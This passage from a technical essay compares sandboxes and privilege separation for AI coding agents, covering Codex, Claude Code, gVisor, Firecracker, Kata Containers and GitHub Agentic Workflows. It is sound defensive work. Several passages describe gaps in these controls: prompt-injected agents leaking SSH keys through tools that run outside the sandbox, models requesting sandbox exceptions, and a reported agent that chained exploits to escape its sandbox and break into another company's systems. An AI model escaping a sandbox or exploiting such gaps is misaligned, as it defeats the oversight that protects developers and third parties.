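The first bind mount makes the whole disk readable, and the next two make `/tmp` and the project writable. The last two make `.git` and `.codex` read-only again, because trusted programs outside the sandbox act on their contents. Codex protects a third directory, `.agents`, the same way. If a protected path does not exist, Codex mounts the empty device `/dev/null` there so the command cannot create the directory.

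Before the command starts, Codex sets `no_new_privs` and loads a seccomp filter that restricts network use. If the user has set up a proxy with an allowlist, the filter also stops the command from creating new Unix sockets once the relay is running. The command can then use the relay but cannot contact Docker or another local service through a socket file.

Codex previously used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block the network, according to Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025). Before the switch to bubblewrap, OpenAI acknowledged in a change note that `.git` and `.codex` were read-only on macOS alone. It made bubblewrap the Linux default in March 2026, according to its *codex-linux-sandbox*. Landlock remains available as an older option, but Codex still uses bubblewrap for policies with nested exceptions that the older model cannot express.

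Because the sandbox starts from the whole disk, the date-fix tests can read the developer's SSH key. OpenAI added an alternative in February 2026. If the policy restricts reading, Codex starts from an empty file tree and adds only the permitted directories, as the test command in the previous section does. Users can request this through permission profiles, which are still in beta:

```toml
default_permissions = "datefix"

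[permissions.datefix]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.datefix.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
```

This profile keeps the project writable, lets Codex read the system files that common tools need, and blocks access to the rest of the disk, apart from temporary directories. It is easy to disable by accident, which makes the SSH key readable again. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex ignores the profile if any loaded configuration file contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, except in some centrally managed installations.

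A profile can also deny access to files that match a pattern, such as every `.env` file in the project. On Linux, Codex searches for matching files before it starts the sandbox. If the user limits the depth of that search, matching files below the limit stay readable.

The network settings are also easy to misconfigure. Enabling network access in workspace-write mode lets commands reach every destination. The domain list takes effect only if the user also turns on the proxy.

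OpenAI (2026) describes stricter rules for its own staff, who may use only the read-only and workspace-write modes. The network policy allows expected domains, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A second agent reviews requests to leave the sandbox and can approve low-risk ones. However, some common commands run outside the sandbox without approval, including ones that list GitHub pull requests or read logs from Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines.

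### How Claude Code applies the limits

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user enables it, and even then, Claude Code by default runs commands without it if a required package is missing. Sandboxed commands can write to the working directory, a temporary directory for that user, and any directories the user has added. Some files in these directories stay read-only, including Claude Code's settings, shell start-up files, and the hooks and configuration inside `.git`. The rest of `.git` is writable, so Claude can run `git commit` in the sandbox. Codex makes all of `.git` read-only, so commits have to run outside its sandbox.

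Because commands can read most of the computer by default and Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to hide, the user has to name them:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": { "denyRead": ["~/.ssh", "~/.aws"] }
  }
}
```

A newer setting, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, denies access to the home directory and most other places that hold user files. The user can also remove individual environment variables.

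Claude Code can now mask credentials that a task needs. The command sees a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real value in requests to hosts the user has allowed. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, which requires an experimental setting. On Linux, a user can mask part of a file by writing a pattern that matches the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the real file readable, so a mistake in the pattern exposes the credential.

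In auto mode, Claude names the hosts that a command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command, so Claude Code does not ask the user about each new domain. The classifier's approval applies only to that command.

On Linux, Claude Code blocks Unix sockets with an optional seccomp filter. Without it, a command can use any visible socket that the developer has permission to use. Since almost the whole disk is visible, that may include Docker's control socket.

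The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in file tools and web tools run outside it. So do hooks, which are commands Claude Code runs automatically at certain points, and local MCP servers, which connect the agent to other tools. A `denyRead` entry for `~/.ssh` does not stop Claude's Read tool, and the domain list does not limit its WebFetch tool. Separate permission rules govern both tools.

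Anthropic therefore considers the shell sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work. It offers a separate program, the sandbox runtime, that runs the entire Claude Code process inside the same kind of bubblewrap sandbox. On Linux, the list of protected files is fixed when this program starts. If the agent later clones a repository, the hooks in the new copy are writable, and Anthropic advises users to review whatever an unattended session has created. Claude Code also needs write access to its own configuration directory, so the user has to protect any settings there that could start programs outside the sandbox in a later session.

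When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude can ask to run it again outside. The user or the classifier decides, depending on the mode, but a rule that already allows the command also allows the retry. If a developer has told Claude Code to always allow `pytest`, for example, tests that fail in the sandbox may run again outside it without a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`, as in the example above, prevents this. Before version 2.1.285, a project's own settings file could override that choice, even though the project may come from a stranger. The user's `false` now takes precedence.

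### Which harms the defaults stop

Both sandboxes work best against mistakes, such as a clean-up script that strays outside the project. Inside the project, such a script can still delete uncommitted work. Codex protects earlier commits by making `.git` read-only, but Claude Code still allows most of that directory to be deleted.

Mistakes made over an allowed connection are harder to stop. If PocketOS had approved its hosting provider's domain for the agent's staging work, a proxy would have let through the request that deleted the production database.

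A model that tries to get around a restriction cannot remove mounts or add a network connection from inside the sandbox, but it can request an exception or use a tool that runs outside. Because the sandbox eliminates routine approval prompts, a larger share of the remaining prompts concern actions outside it. Developers may read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them, but a careless approval also does more damage.

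Anthropic claimed in 2025 that even a successful prompt injection could neither steal SSH keys nor contact an attacker's server. In its current manual, Anthropic says that the sandbox reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary. Under the default settings, a deceived agent can run a command that prints an SSH key. The key then enters the model's context, which Claude Code sends to the model's provider, and the agent also has web tools outside the sandbox. If an approved domain accepts uploads, the command can send the key there directly. The 2025 claim is much easier to defend if the user also blocks both shell commands and file tools from reading credentials.

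A malicious dependency faces the same file and network limits when the tests load it. But it can change the project's source or build scripts, which the developer may later run outside the sandbox. OpenAI therefore advises treating such writes as sensitive. A test gate usually doesn't need write access, so the driver can run the tests with read-only source even though the agent needs to write to the project while editing.

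A malicious package can also contain an attack on the kernel. Seccomp could make this harder by blocking unused system calls, but OpenAI describes Codex's filter as a network filter, and Claude Code's optional one is meant to block Unix sockets. Installing the sandbox can even expose more of the kernel. By default, Ubuntu 24.04 and later use AppArmor, an access-control system, to stop `bwrap` from creating user namespaces. Anthropic's instructions exempt only `bwrap`, while the command OpenAI suggests lifts the restriction for every program on the machine. Where a security policy requires separate kernels for the agent and the host, Anthropic recommends a virtual machine.

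## The case for giving untrusted code its own kernel

Suppose a package in the date-fix tests does contain an attack on the kernel. In a light sandbox, the same kernel hides the SSH key, blocks writes to the source and cuts off the network, so code that takes control of it gets past all three restrictions. The open-source gVisor project, which offers an alternative, describes a program in such a sandbox as one system call away from compromising the host. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, likewise concludes that a single kernel vulnerability is enough to escape a container.

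A light sandbox can use seccomp to reduce the part of the kernel that code can reach, but how far depends on how well the filter's author knows the program. *Firecracker* (Agache et al., 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, whereas a typical installation of Ubuntu 15.04 needed 224, along with 52 kinds of `ioctl`, a call that carries device-specific commands. A filter for a known program can stay near the lower figure, but one for whatever an agent may write or install has to stay near the higher one, or tests will fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. Seccomp therefore leaves more of the kernel exposed to unfamiliar code than to code the developer knows well.

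Engineers who favour a separate kernel assume that untrusted code may attack whichever kernel answers its system calls, so they give it a kernel other than the host's. The host kernel then receives a much narrower set of requests, which come from a trusted program in between. These requests tend to run well-tested kernel code. Agache and colleagues cite research that found only 3 per cent of kernel bugs in frequently used paths. In their experience, a virtual machine monitor, the host program that runs a virtual machine, mostly uses those paths.

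gVisor, Firecracker and Kata Containers differ in what they put between the code and the host, and so in what happens when the tests open `/work/app/dates.py`. In the bubblewrap sandbox described earlier, the host kernel does all the work. It follows the path through the sandbox's mounts, checks the permission bits and opens the file.

### gVisor: a kernel that runs as an ordinary program

The main component of gVisor is the Sentry, a new implementation of Linux's system calls, memory management, file handling and networking in the Go programming language. For the tests, the Sentry is the kernel. For the host, it is an ordinary process with very few rights. A file request proceeds like this:

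1. The tests make the system call that opens a file, and gVisor intercepts it. By default it uses seccomp for this, as a way to catch every call instead of blocking some of them.
2. The Sentry looks up the path in its own file tree.
3. The file itself is on the host's disk. A helper process called the Gofer has already assembled a tree that contains only the sandbox's files, and has passed the Sentry a file descriptor for each mount point.
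4. The Sentry makes a system call of its own to open the file relative to one of those descriptors. A filter on the Sentry requires a flag that prevents this call from opening a symbolic link.
5. The host kernel opens the file, and the Sentry gives the tests a file number from its own table.

Many requests never reach the host. For example, when the tests request their process ID, the Sentry returns it from its own list of processes, which does not appear on the host.

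The fourth step is a compromise. Originally, the Gofer opened every file, and the Sentry's filter prevented the Sentry from opening any. gVisor (2023) changed this default because the extra round trips were slow, and acknowledged that the sandbox now relies less on system-call filters and more on Linux's own file isolation. An attacker who takes over the Sentry therefore faces some of the same kernel features that bubblewrap relies on.

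The option `--directfs=false` restores the older arrangement. gVisor's *Filesystem* also describes EROFS, a read-only image format. gVisor maps the image into the Sentry's memory, so reading a file requires no file request to the host. This format would suit a test gate with read-only source. The driver could pack the patched project into an image before each run.

An attacker needs a flaw in the Sentry and then another in the host kernel to reach the host. The Sentry shares no code with Linux, so a known Linux flaw is unlikely to work against it. It is also written in Go, which prevents most of the memory errors behind attacks on kernels written in C. An attacker who takes over the Sentry controls only a confined process, which in the usual configuration cannot start programs or open network connections on the host. The drawback is that programs cannot use any kernel feature that gVisor's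 developers have not rebuilt.

### Firecracker: a small virtual machine with few devices

Amazon built Firecracker for Lambda, a cloud service that runs short programs for hundreds of thousands of customers on shared machines. Lambda originally used containers to separate each customer's programs from one another, and virtual machines to separate customers. Amazon was unhappy with the trade-off between security and compatibility in containers, and in 2018 it began moving every program into a microVM, a minimal virtual machine with its own kernel. Ordinary virtual machines took seconds to start, while Firecracker's took about an eighth of a second.

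A microVM contains a real Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. When the tests open `dates.py`, the guest kernel follows the path and checks the permissions, as the host kernel did under bubblewrap. If the data is not already in the guest's memory, the guest kernel works out which disk blocks it needs and requests them from a virtual disk. The Firecracker process on the host then reads the corresponding part of a disk-image file. The host kernel therefore receives a request for bytes from one file, and never has to interpret a path, permission bit or symbolic link that the tests have chosen.

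Agache and colleagues gave Firecracker's guests a virtual disk instead of a shared folder because filesystem code is large and complex, and a guest that can request only blocks can reach little of the host's filesystem code. They limited the other virtual hardware to a network card, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. QEMU, a general-purpose program for running virtual machines, supported more than 40 devices at the time and had more than 1.4 million lines of code, compared with about 50,000 in Firecracker.

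An attacker who takes over the guest kernel gains very little, because the design treats that kernel as untrusted. The attacker next needs a flaw in one of the virtual devices, which would give control of the Firecracker process. A program called the jailer has already confined that process with namespaces, an almost empty file tree and a seccomp filter that allowed 24 system calls and 30 `ioctl` commands in 2020. To escape this confinement, the attacker needs a flaw in the host kernel.

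The jailer uses the same features as a light sandbox. They work better here because Firecracker's developers know exactly which system calls their program makes. But Firecracker also depends on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, and KVM had about 120,000 lines of code. A guest that exploited a flaw in KVM directly would bypass both the Firecracker process and the jail.

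A virtual disk is less convenient than a shared folder because the driver has to copy the patched project into a disk image before the tests start, and it needs a way to get the result out. In Lambda, a small program in each microVM exchanges requests and results with a host process over a network connection. Agache and colleagues treat the protocol between them as a security boundary because an attacker may control one end of it. A driver that reads test results from a microVM faces the same risk.

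### Kata Containers: a virtual machine behind a container interface

Many organisations already run their tests in containers, and Kata Containers lets them keep the same tools. A container manager normally calls `runc`, which sets up namespaces and filters and starts the process on the host's kernel. Kata Containers replaces `runc` and starts the process inside a virtual machine. According to Kata Containers' *Guest assets*, the virtual machine boots a very small Linux system, whose first process creates a container inside the guest and runs the requested command there.

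The tests' request to open `dates.py` goes to the guest kernel, as it does with Firecracker. If Kata shares the project directory from the host, it can use virtio-fs, a file-sharing system for virtual machines. KVM Forum's *virtio-fs* presents a design in which the guest kernel sends the request as a message to `virtiofsd`, a helper process on the host that works with the real files. Sharing a directory saves the driver from building a disk image, but it exposes more host code to the guest, because `virtiofsd` has to handle names, directories and links, while a disk image only needs the host to read and write numbered blocks.

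To reach the host, an attacker has to get out of the container, take over the guest kernel, and then find a flaw in the virtual machine monitor, in KVM or in the file-sharing helper. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Kata-Containers/Kata-Containers/Src/Runtime package* lists a 2026 flaw that let a container's user run code as root in the guest but, as far as the developers understood, did not affect the host. Another flaw made an escape from guest to host possible. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026), one configuration of Kata before version 3.31.0 ran the file-sharing helper as root without any confinement of its own. Firecracker's jailer is a precaution against this kind of failure, where nothing limits what a host program can do if it has a bug.

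### Separate kernels for coding agents

The gVisor project recommends its sandbox for AI agents that fix bugs in real repositories. These agents install packages, run tests and retry many times, so they need strict sandboxes that take few resources to start in large numbers. E2B and Vercel Sandbox, two commercial services that run code for AI agents, use Firecracker.

The Agent Sandbox project gives organisations that use Kubernetes a standard way to request an isolated environment. It adds a Sandbox object type, which represents a single environment that has a stable identity and can keep its state. Templates hold common settings, and a pool of sandboxes started in advance shortens the wait. The `runtimeClassName` field selects gVisor or Kata.

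Agent Sandbox's *Kata Containers Isolation* presents a separate kernel as an optional way to harden a sandbox. If a sandbox's configuration doesn't specify a runtime, Kubernetes uses the cluster's default, which is usually an ordinary container on the host's kernel. An administrator who installs Agent Sandbox for its isolation therefore has to check this setting. In an example configuration, Podala Narasimha selects gVisor, withholds the token that programs in a cluster normally receive for contacting Kubernetes, makes the root filesystem read-only and limits the sandbox to one processor and 1 GiB of memory. All of these settings except gVisor would be just as useful on a shared kernel.

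Docker Sandboxes, which Docker released in January 2026, runs a coding agent in a microVM on the developer's computer. The microVM has its own Docker service, so the agent can build and start containers without access to the host's Docker socket.

Developers who use Claude Code cloud sessions do not have to run a virtual machine themselves, because Anthropic runs each session in one that it manages. A proxy restricts the session's network access to an allowlist. A second proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and issues credentials with narrower permissions for use inside it. An organisation that sends sessions to its own infrastructure has to provide these protections itself.

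*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM sandbox for Claude Code on Apple computers, designed to feel like working directly on the machine. When the developer types `sidekernel` in a project directory, a monitor program based on Apple's Virtualization framework boots a reduced Linux kernel from the Kata project with an Ubuntu file tree. A small program inside the microVM mounts the project through virtio-fs and watches for newly opened ports, which SideKernel makes available on the developer's `localhost`. Claude's credentials stay on the Mac, where a proxy adds them to requests to Anthropic, except when the developer first logs in from inside the sandbox. SideKernel then moves the credentials out and deletes the copy in the sandbox.

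The design assumes that the agent is hostile and has full privileges inside the microVM. Prasakis nevertheless accepts some risks for convenience. The agent can change or destroy anything in the mounted directory, and automatic port forwarding can expose a malicious service to the host. The network control is also crude. The user can allow all outside traffic or block everything except Anthropic's API, but can't allowlist other hosts, such as a package server.

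Prasakis began with an informal survey of 80 people, a third of whom worked in security. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 were using a sandbox, and 12 of those used Docker Sandboxes. Current and former sandbox users complained most often about networking, sharing files and having to set up their tools again. Prasakis turned these complaints into 23 tests of whether a sandbox has a particular feature, such as keeping installed packages after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and three other microVM tools passed 12.

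These results suggest that a microVM can offer most of the conveniences developers miss. They are not evidence that it is secure or fast, because the tests measured neither, and SideKernel has not had a formal security review. Prasakis also designed and scored the tests, which may have favoured the features SideKernel was built to provide.

### Access that the guest receives from the host

A separate kernel does not help if the host gives the guest access to what needs protection. gVisor's trial command, `runsc do`, lets the sandbox read the host's entire file system by default. If the date-fix tests ran in that sandbox and tried to read the SSH key, the Sentry would handle the request correctly and return the key. The token that PocketOS's agent misused would also have worked from inside a virtual machine.

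Anthropic similarly warns that under any of its isolation options, including virtual machines, an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read, and an agent with a writable project directory can still change the code there.

A test gate is fairly simple to contain. The driver copies the project into the guest and takes out only the exit code and the log, so nothing the tests write becomes a file in the developer's project. An interactive agent is harder to contain because the developer wants its edits back. A proxy can keep credentials out of the guest, as in SideKernel and Anthropic's cloud sessions, but hostile code in the guest may still be able to misuse a token it can't see by sending requests to the proxy.

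### Flaws in the separating layer

Virtual machine software also has security flaws. gVisor's *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualization hardware alone makes a system safer. Some virtual devices run inside the host kernel and can be more complicated than a simple system call, and the host programs that support a virtual machine often run without a sandbox. gVisor's developers have a stake in this comparison because gVisor can work without virtual machines, but the flaw in Kata's file-sharing helper supports their point about host programs.

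Sandboxes with separate kernels can still share a processor. In a side-channel attack, a program infers another program's secrets from that program's effects on shared hardware, such as changes in how long a memory access takes. gVisor relies on the host and the hardware to defend against such attacks. For Firecracker, Agache and colleagues recommend turning off hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a processor core. They also recommend several kernel settings and particular kinds of memory. They consider these measures necessary in a public cloud but accept that other operators may skip some for better performance. For a developer who runs one agent on a laptop, the agent reading a shared file is a more likely problem than a side-channel attack.

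The main reply to all of this is that an attacker now needs several flaws instead of one, each in a small piece of software with few functions. This argument is strong when the threat is a package carrying a ready-made attack on Linux, but weaker when the attacker can find new flaws and combine them. Prasakis cites an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which an autonomous agent found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, escaped its sandbox and the local network, and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The agent defeated controls meant to restrict network access, so a stronger kernel boundary might not have stopped it. But if a model can find such a chain in one set of defences, requiring a chain does not guarantee that another set will hold.

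### Tests that need a GPU

Tests of machine-learning code often need a graphics processor (GPU), which is much harder to isolate than a disk. A program controls a GPU through the host's driver, a large piece of kernel code with many specialised `ioctl` commands. gVisor generally doesn't reimplement these device-specific interfaces or pass them through, because each one would expose more of the host, so supporting a GPU requires an exception. Firecracker's developers started from the virtual machine monitor in Chrome OS and removed its GPU support.

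Other virtual machine monitors can assign a whole GPU to one guest. This keeps the guest away from the host's GPU driver, but it ties up expensive hardware and gives untrusted code direct control of a device that another guest may use later. Separating the tests is more practical. The date fix needs only a processor, memory and files, so its tests can run in a microVM. Tests that need a GPU can run on a machine that holds nothing else of value.

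### NVIDIA's ranking of controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which looks for security weaknesses in AI systems, does not put a separate kernel at the top of its list. It considers three controls mandatory for coding agents:

- blocking network access to arbitrary sites
- blocking writes outside the project's workspace
- blocking writes to configuration files, including those inside the workspace

The team recommends but does not require virtualization, blocking reads outside the workspace, and keeping secrets away from the agent. This ranking reflects the team's experience with prompt injection, where an attacker can often succeed through an open network connection or a writable start-up file, without a kernel flaw. A team mainly worried about malicious packages from a skilled adversary could reasonably rank a separate kernel higher.

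A microVM that shares only the project directory prevents writes to the rest of the host's files, because they do not exist in the guest. Network access still needs a separate restriction, or the guest may be able to contact any server. The agent's configuration files also need separate protection, because the shared directory often contains them, including hooks, and an altered hook can run on the host the next time the developer starts the agent there.

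## The case for separating sandboxed checks from privileged steps

A program needs a token to push the date fix to the shared repository, but the tests can run without one. Engineers who favour separating authority assume that the code in the sandbox is hostile, so they keep everything worth stealing out of it and have a small driver perform the few steps that require a credential or write access.

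The strength of the sandbox still matters under this arrangement, but an escape does less damage. If test code escapes on a rented machine that holds no keys and that the driver deletes after each run, it can use some processor time and whatever network access the machine has. If it escapes on the developer's laptop, it can reach the SSH key, the cloud credentials and every other project.

### Least privilege and OpenSSH

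The idea is much older than coding agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, sets out eight design principles. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege. PocketOS's token broke this rule because the company wanted it for one limited function, but it could also delete a database.

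Another principle, economy of mechanism, is to keep protection mechanisms small and simple. Normal use of a system doesn't reveal improper routes into it, because normal users don't try them. Somebody has to find them by inspecting the code line by line, which is practical only if there isn't much code. This is also a reason to keep the driver small.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended "separation of privilege," in which a lock needs two keys held by different people or programs, so that deceiving one of them isn't enough to open it. Later engineers used the similar term "privilege separation" for dividing a program into a part that has special rights and a part that does not.

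Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) divided OpenSSH in this way in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*. OpenSSH's server lets people log in to a computer over a network. It needs root's powers throughout a session, for example to prove the computer's identity with a private key and to open terminals. Before the change, the process that handled a connection ran entirely as root, so an error in any part of it, even the code that decompressed network data, could give a stranger control of the machine.

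In the new design, a process called the monitor keeps root privileges, and an unprivileged child process handles all the network traffic. Until the user has logged in, the child runs under an otherwise unused user ID and can access only an empty directory. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to the monitor, which checks the request and carries it out. The child never receives the private key, so it sends the monitor the data to sign and gets a signature back. The monitor also tracks the login's progress. It accepts some requests only once and others only at a certain stage, and it shuts down if it receives a request it does not allow.

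Provos and colleagues counted 8,391 lines of code that remained privileged, or 32.3 per cent of the total including outside libraries. For OpenSSH's own code, the share was 25 per cent. They roughly estimate that, if programming errors are spread evenly, about two thirds of future flaws would give an attacker no extra privileges. The server's history is better evidence. They found that the design would have limited the damage from five known flaws, some discovered only after they wrote it. One was in an outside compression library, so inspecting OpenSSH's own code could not have revealed it.

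The analysis assumes that the kernel's system calls are secure. The monitor and the child share a kernel, so a kernel flaw could still give the child the monitor's privileges.

A test gate can be split into privileged and unprivileged parts more cleanly than a login server can. OpenSSH's child process has to keep requesting privileged operations while an untrusted client is connected, so the monitor must answer requests from a process that may be under attack. The date-fix tests need no privileged operations, so the driver can wait until they finish, read a number and a log, and only then use its token.

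### One patch from start to finish

Suppose the agent has edited the date-handling code in its own sandbox and given the driver a patch, a text file that lists the lines to add and remove. The table shows the steps the patch goes through to reach the shared repository. The last column lists what each step assumes is correct, and the step treats everything else as possibly hostile.

| Step | Who acts | Privilege held | Input trusted |
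|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take a clean snapshot | Driver | Token that can only read the repository | The commit that the driver has chosen |
| 2. Install dependencies | Set-up sandbox | Network access to the package server, write access to `.venv` | The list of packages in the snapshot |
| 3. Apply the patch to a scratch copy | Patch sandbox, offline | Write access to the scratch copy | The snapshot |
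| 4. Run the gates | Test sandbox, read-only and offline | Read access to the scratch copy and packages, temporary space in memory | None |
| 5. Return a bounded result | Driver | Read access to the exit code and a log of limited length | The exit code, as a report of how the process ended |
| 6. Recompute the diff | Driver | Read access to the snapshot and the scratch copy | The snapshot |
| 7. Commit and push | Driver | Token for one repository, which the repository's rules keep off the main branch | The recomputed diff and the driver's own rules |

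**Snapshot.** The driver has to read the repository, because the repository may be private and require a token. It exports the files of a single commit and records the commit's ID. It leaves out `.git` and never copies the developer's working directory, since either may contain credentials.

Dependency installation is best kept away from the driver because packages can run their own code while they install, and this step needs the network. The set-up sandbox can contact the package server but has no repository token. It installs the versions listed in the snapshot, which ideally also lists a cryptographic hash for each file so that the server cannot substitute another one. A file that matches its hash may still be malicious.

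The driver installs packages before it applies the patch, because otherwise the patch could add a package whose code would run with network access. If the patch changes the list of dependencies, the driver should stop and ask a person.

Whoever writes a patch chooses which files it names, so a patch could try to change files it shouldn't. The program that applies it therefore runs in a sandbox that can write only to a scratch copy of the files. Having the driver apply the patch would be simpler, but then a program with access to tokens would be interpreting potentially hostile text.

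The gate tests run with the `bwrap` command shown earlier, without keys, a network connection or write access to the source. Mounting the source read-only also ensures that the driver later pushes the same files the tests ran on.

The driver accepts an exit code and a log from the sandbox, and cuts the log off at a fixed length. It treats a test run that times out as a failure. It never acts on a file name, command or address in the log, because hostile code could have planted it there. Hostile code may also be able to forge a pass, so an exit code of zero is required for pushing the patch but isn't enough.

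The driver computes the diff itself by comparing the scratch copy with the snapshot, leaving out `.venv`. If a program in the sandbox did this, it could return a harmless diff for a harmful change. The driver then applies its own rules to the diff. For the date fix, these might allow changes to `app/dates.py` and its test file, and reject symbolic links and anything longer than a few hundred lines.

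The driver creates the commit in its own clone of the repository, fetches the write token and pushes to a new branch. The test processes have already exited, so none of them run while the driver holds the token. A person can review the branch before merging it.

Only the first and last steps use a repository token, and neither runs any code from the project.

### The read-only agent job in GitHub Agentic Workflows

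GitHub, which hosts code repositories, has built a large system called Agentic Workflows on the same principle. GitHub (2026) released it as a public preview in June. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that it became generally available on 28 October, on free and paid plans. The system runs coding agents in GitHub Actions, the company's service for automated jobs such as testing each submitted change. A project's maintainer describes the task in plain English below a block of settings, and a compiler turns the file into an ordinary Actions workflow.

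For the date fix, the settings might include:

```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
network:
  allowed:
    - defaults
    - python
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    max: 1
    draft: true
    allowed-files:
      - app/dates.py
      - tests/test_dates.py
```

The agent can read the code and the GitHub issues (bug reports and similar discussions). It can contact some basic services and Python's package server. It can also ask for one pull request, a proposed change that others can review before merging. The pull request must be a draft and can change only the two listed files.

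In an ordinary Actions job, every process can read the tokens in the machine's environment variables and configuration files, as GitHub's *Under the hood* explains. GitHub's engineers assumed that an agent would try to read and write things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels and misuse the permitted ones. They therefore put the agent in a Docker container on the job's virtual machine and surrounded it with three trusted containers:

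- A firewall passes web traffic only to domains on an egress allowlist.
- An API proxy holds the token for the AI model's provider and adds it to the agent's requests.
- A gateway starts the agent's MCP servers and holds their credentials.

The agent can use these services but never receives their tokens. However, the API proxy only hides the model token. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns against relying on the proxy to tell callers apart once arbitrary code is running in the agent's container, so a malicious test could make requests to the model at the project's expense.

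A coding agent also needs compilers and other programs that are already on the virtual machine. GitHub mounts the machine's whole file system read-only at `/host` in the container instead of installing these programs again. It then covers selected paths with empty tmpfs directories and makes `/host` the agent's root directory. The agent can run the machine's copy of Python, but the covered directories appear empty to it.

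Like any sandbox that starts from the host's file tree, this one exposes whatever the designer forgets to mask. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to instead list what a program may access. *Security Architecture* describes a mode that mounts only some of the system directories, read-only, but makes the home directory and `/tmp` writable. Any later step in the same job that reads either directory has to treat its contents as untrusted.

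### Buffered writes and narrow write jobs

To open a pull request, the agent calls a tool that records the request in a file, which doesn't change anything on GitHub yet. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists more than 50 kinds of write that a maintainer can enable, most with a default limit. For example, an agent can normally create one issue and post one comment per run. These limits prevent a deceived agent from flooding a project with hundreds of issues.

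After the agent exits, Actions stores the requests and the agent's code changes as an artifact, a saved output that later jobs can download. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) prohibits passing requests through environment variables, network connections or shared directories. Artifact storage controls access, keeps a record and makes tampering evident, but GitHub says the other channels do not.

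A detection job then examines the artifact, with no write permission and no access to the agent's running environment. By default, it uses the same AI engine as the agent, with instructions to look for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the engine outputs yes or no for each, and a single yes stops the workflow before any write. The workflow also stops if the detection job breaks down. Maintainers can add conventional security scanners, replace the AI check with them, or turn detection off.

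If the artifact passes, separate jobs, each with narrow permissions, carry out the writes. A job that posts a comment can write to issues but can't change code. The job that opens the pull request needs write access to both code and pull requests.

These jobs also run fixed checks that involve no AI model. They check the structure of each request, count the requests, clean the text and remove links to unapproved domains. They then confirm that the workflow may write to the target repository and resolve references to other items. They call GitHub's API only after completing these steps. If the limit is three pull requests and the agent requests four, the job rejects all four.

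GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes further checks that code changes must pass. The write job checks out a fresh copy of the repository and applies the agent's commits to a new branch, much as the driver in the earlier example pushes from its own clone. By default, it rejects a change to more than 100 files or larger than 1,024 kilobytes. It also rejects changes to protected files, including dependency lists, workflows, agent instruction files and files in any top-level directory whose name starts with a dot. If the main branch has changed in the meantime and Git can't combine the two versions, the pull request shows the conflict for a person to resolve.

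Unlike the driver in the table, GitHub's write job does not wait for a separate test run. By default, a pull request from an agentic workflow doesn't start the project's automatic tests either. If the agent writes in the description that all tests pass, reviewers can't confirm that until somebody runs them. The default does have a security benefit, because the tests may run with secrets that the agent never had.

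### Separating authority by time or by request

The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex first runs a set-up phase with network access to install the project's dependencies. This phase can use any secrets the user has configured, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts. The agent then works offline unless the user enables internet access. If the date-fix application uses a private package server, the set-up phase can use the server's password to install packages, but the agent has no access to it when editing the code and running the tests.

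This arrangement needs no proxy and suits any secret that only the installation requires. But a malicious package that runs code while it installs has access to both the password and the network. The set-up script can also accidentally leave the password exposed by saving a copy in a configuration file, which may remain after the original is removed. Using a password that only allows package downloads limits the damage in both cases.

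Anthropic's cloud sessions for Claude Code need a credential while the agent is working, because the agent pushes its own commits. A proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine. Inside the machine, Git logs in to the proxy with a credential of limited scope. For each push, the proxy verifies this credential, the destination repository and the branch. If the push is going to the branch configured for the session, the proxy attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

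The agent can therefore save its work as often as needed, which is convenient in a long session. However, the proxy forwards each push immediately, while GitHub's workflows hold all writes until the agent exits and can then examine them together. The branch check also covers only where a commit goes, so hostile code in the session could push a harmful commit to the permitted branch. Whoever merges that branch therefore has to review it as untrusted code.

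| | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Codex cloud | Claude Code cloud sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the credential is while the agent works | In separate containers and later jobs | Removed after set-up | In a proxy outside the virtual machine |
| When a write takes place | After the agent has exited and the checks have passed | Outside the scope of the two phases | At each push |
| What the system checks | Type, number and content of the requests, files changed | Nothing at the change of phase; it removes the secrets | Credential, repository and branch |

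### Harm through a permitted write

A patch can follow every rule about files, size and branches and still be harmful. For example, the date fix might change only `app/dates.py` but contain a subtle error that lets expired accounts log in. GitHub acknowledges in its specification that an agent may produce content that looks legitimate and stays within the limits but is wrong for the situation, and it recommends monitoring and periodic review.

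The risk grows after the code is merged. The sandbox contained nothing worth stealing, but the finished application runs on a server with access to the customer database, and colleagues will run the new code on their laptops, perhaps without a sandbox. Separating authority protects the credentials while the agent works and the tests run, but it does not make the code safe for everyone who runs it later.

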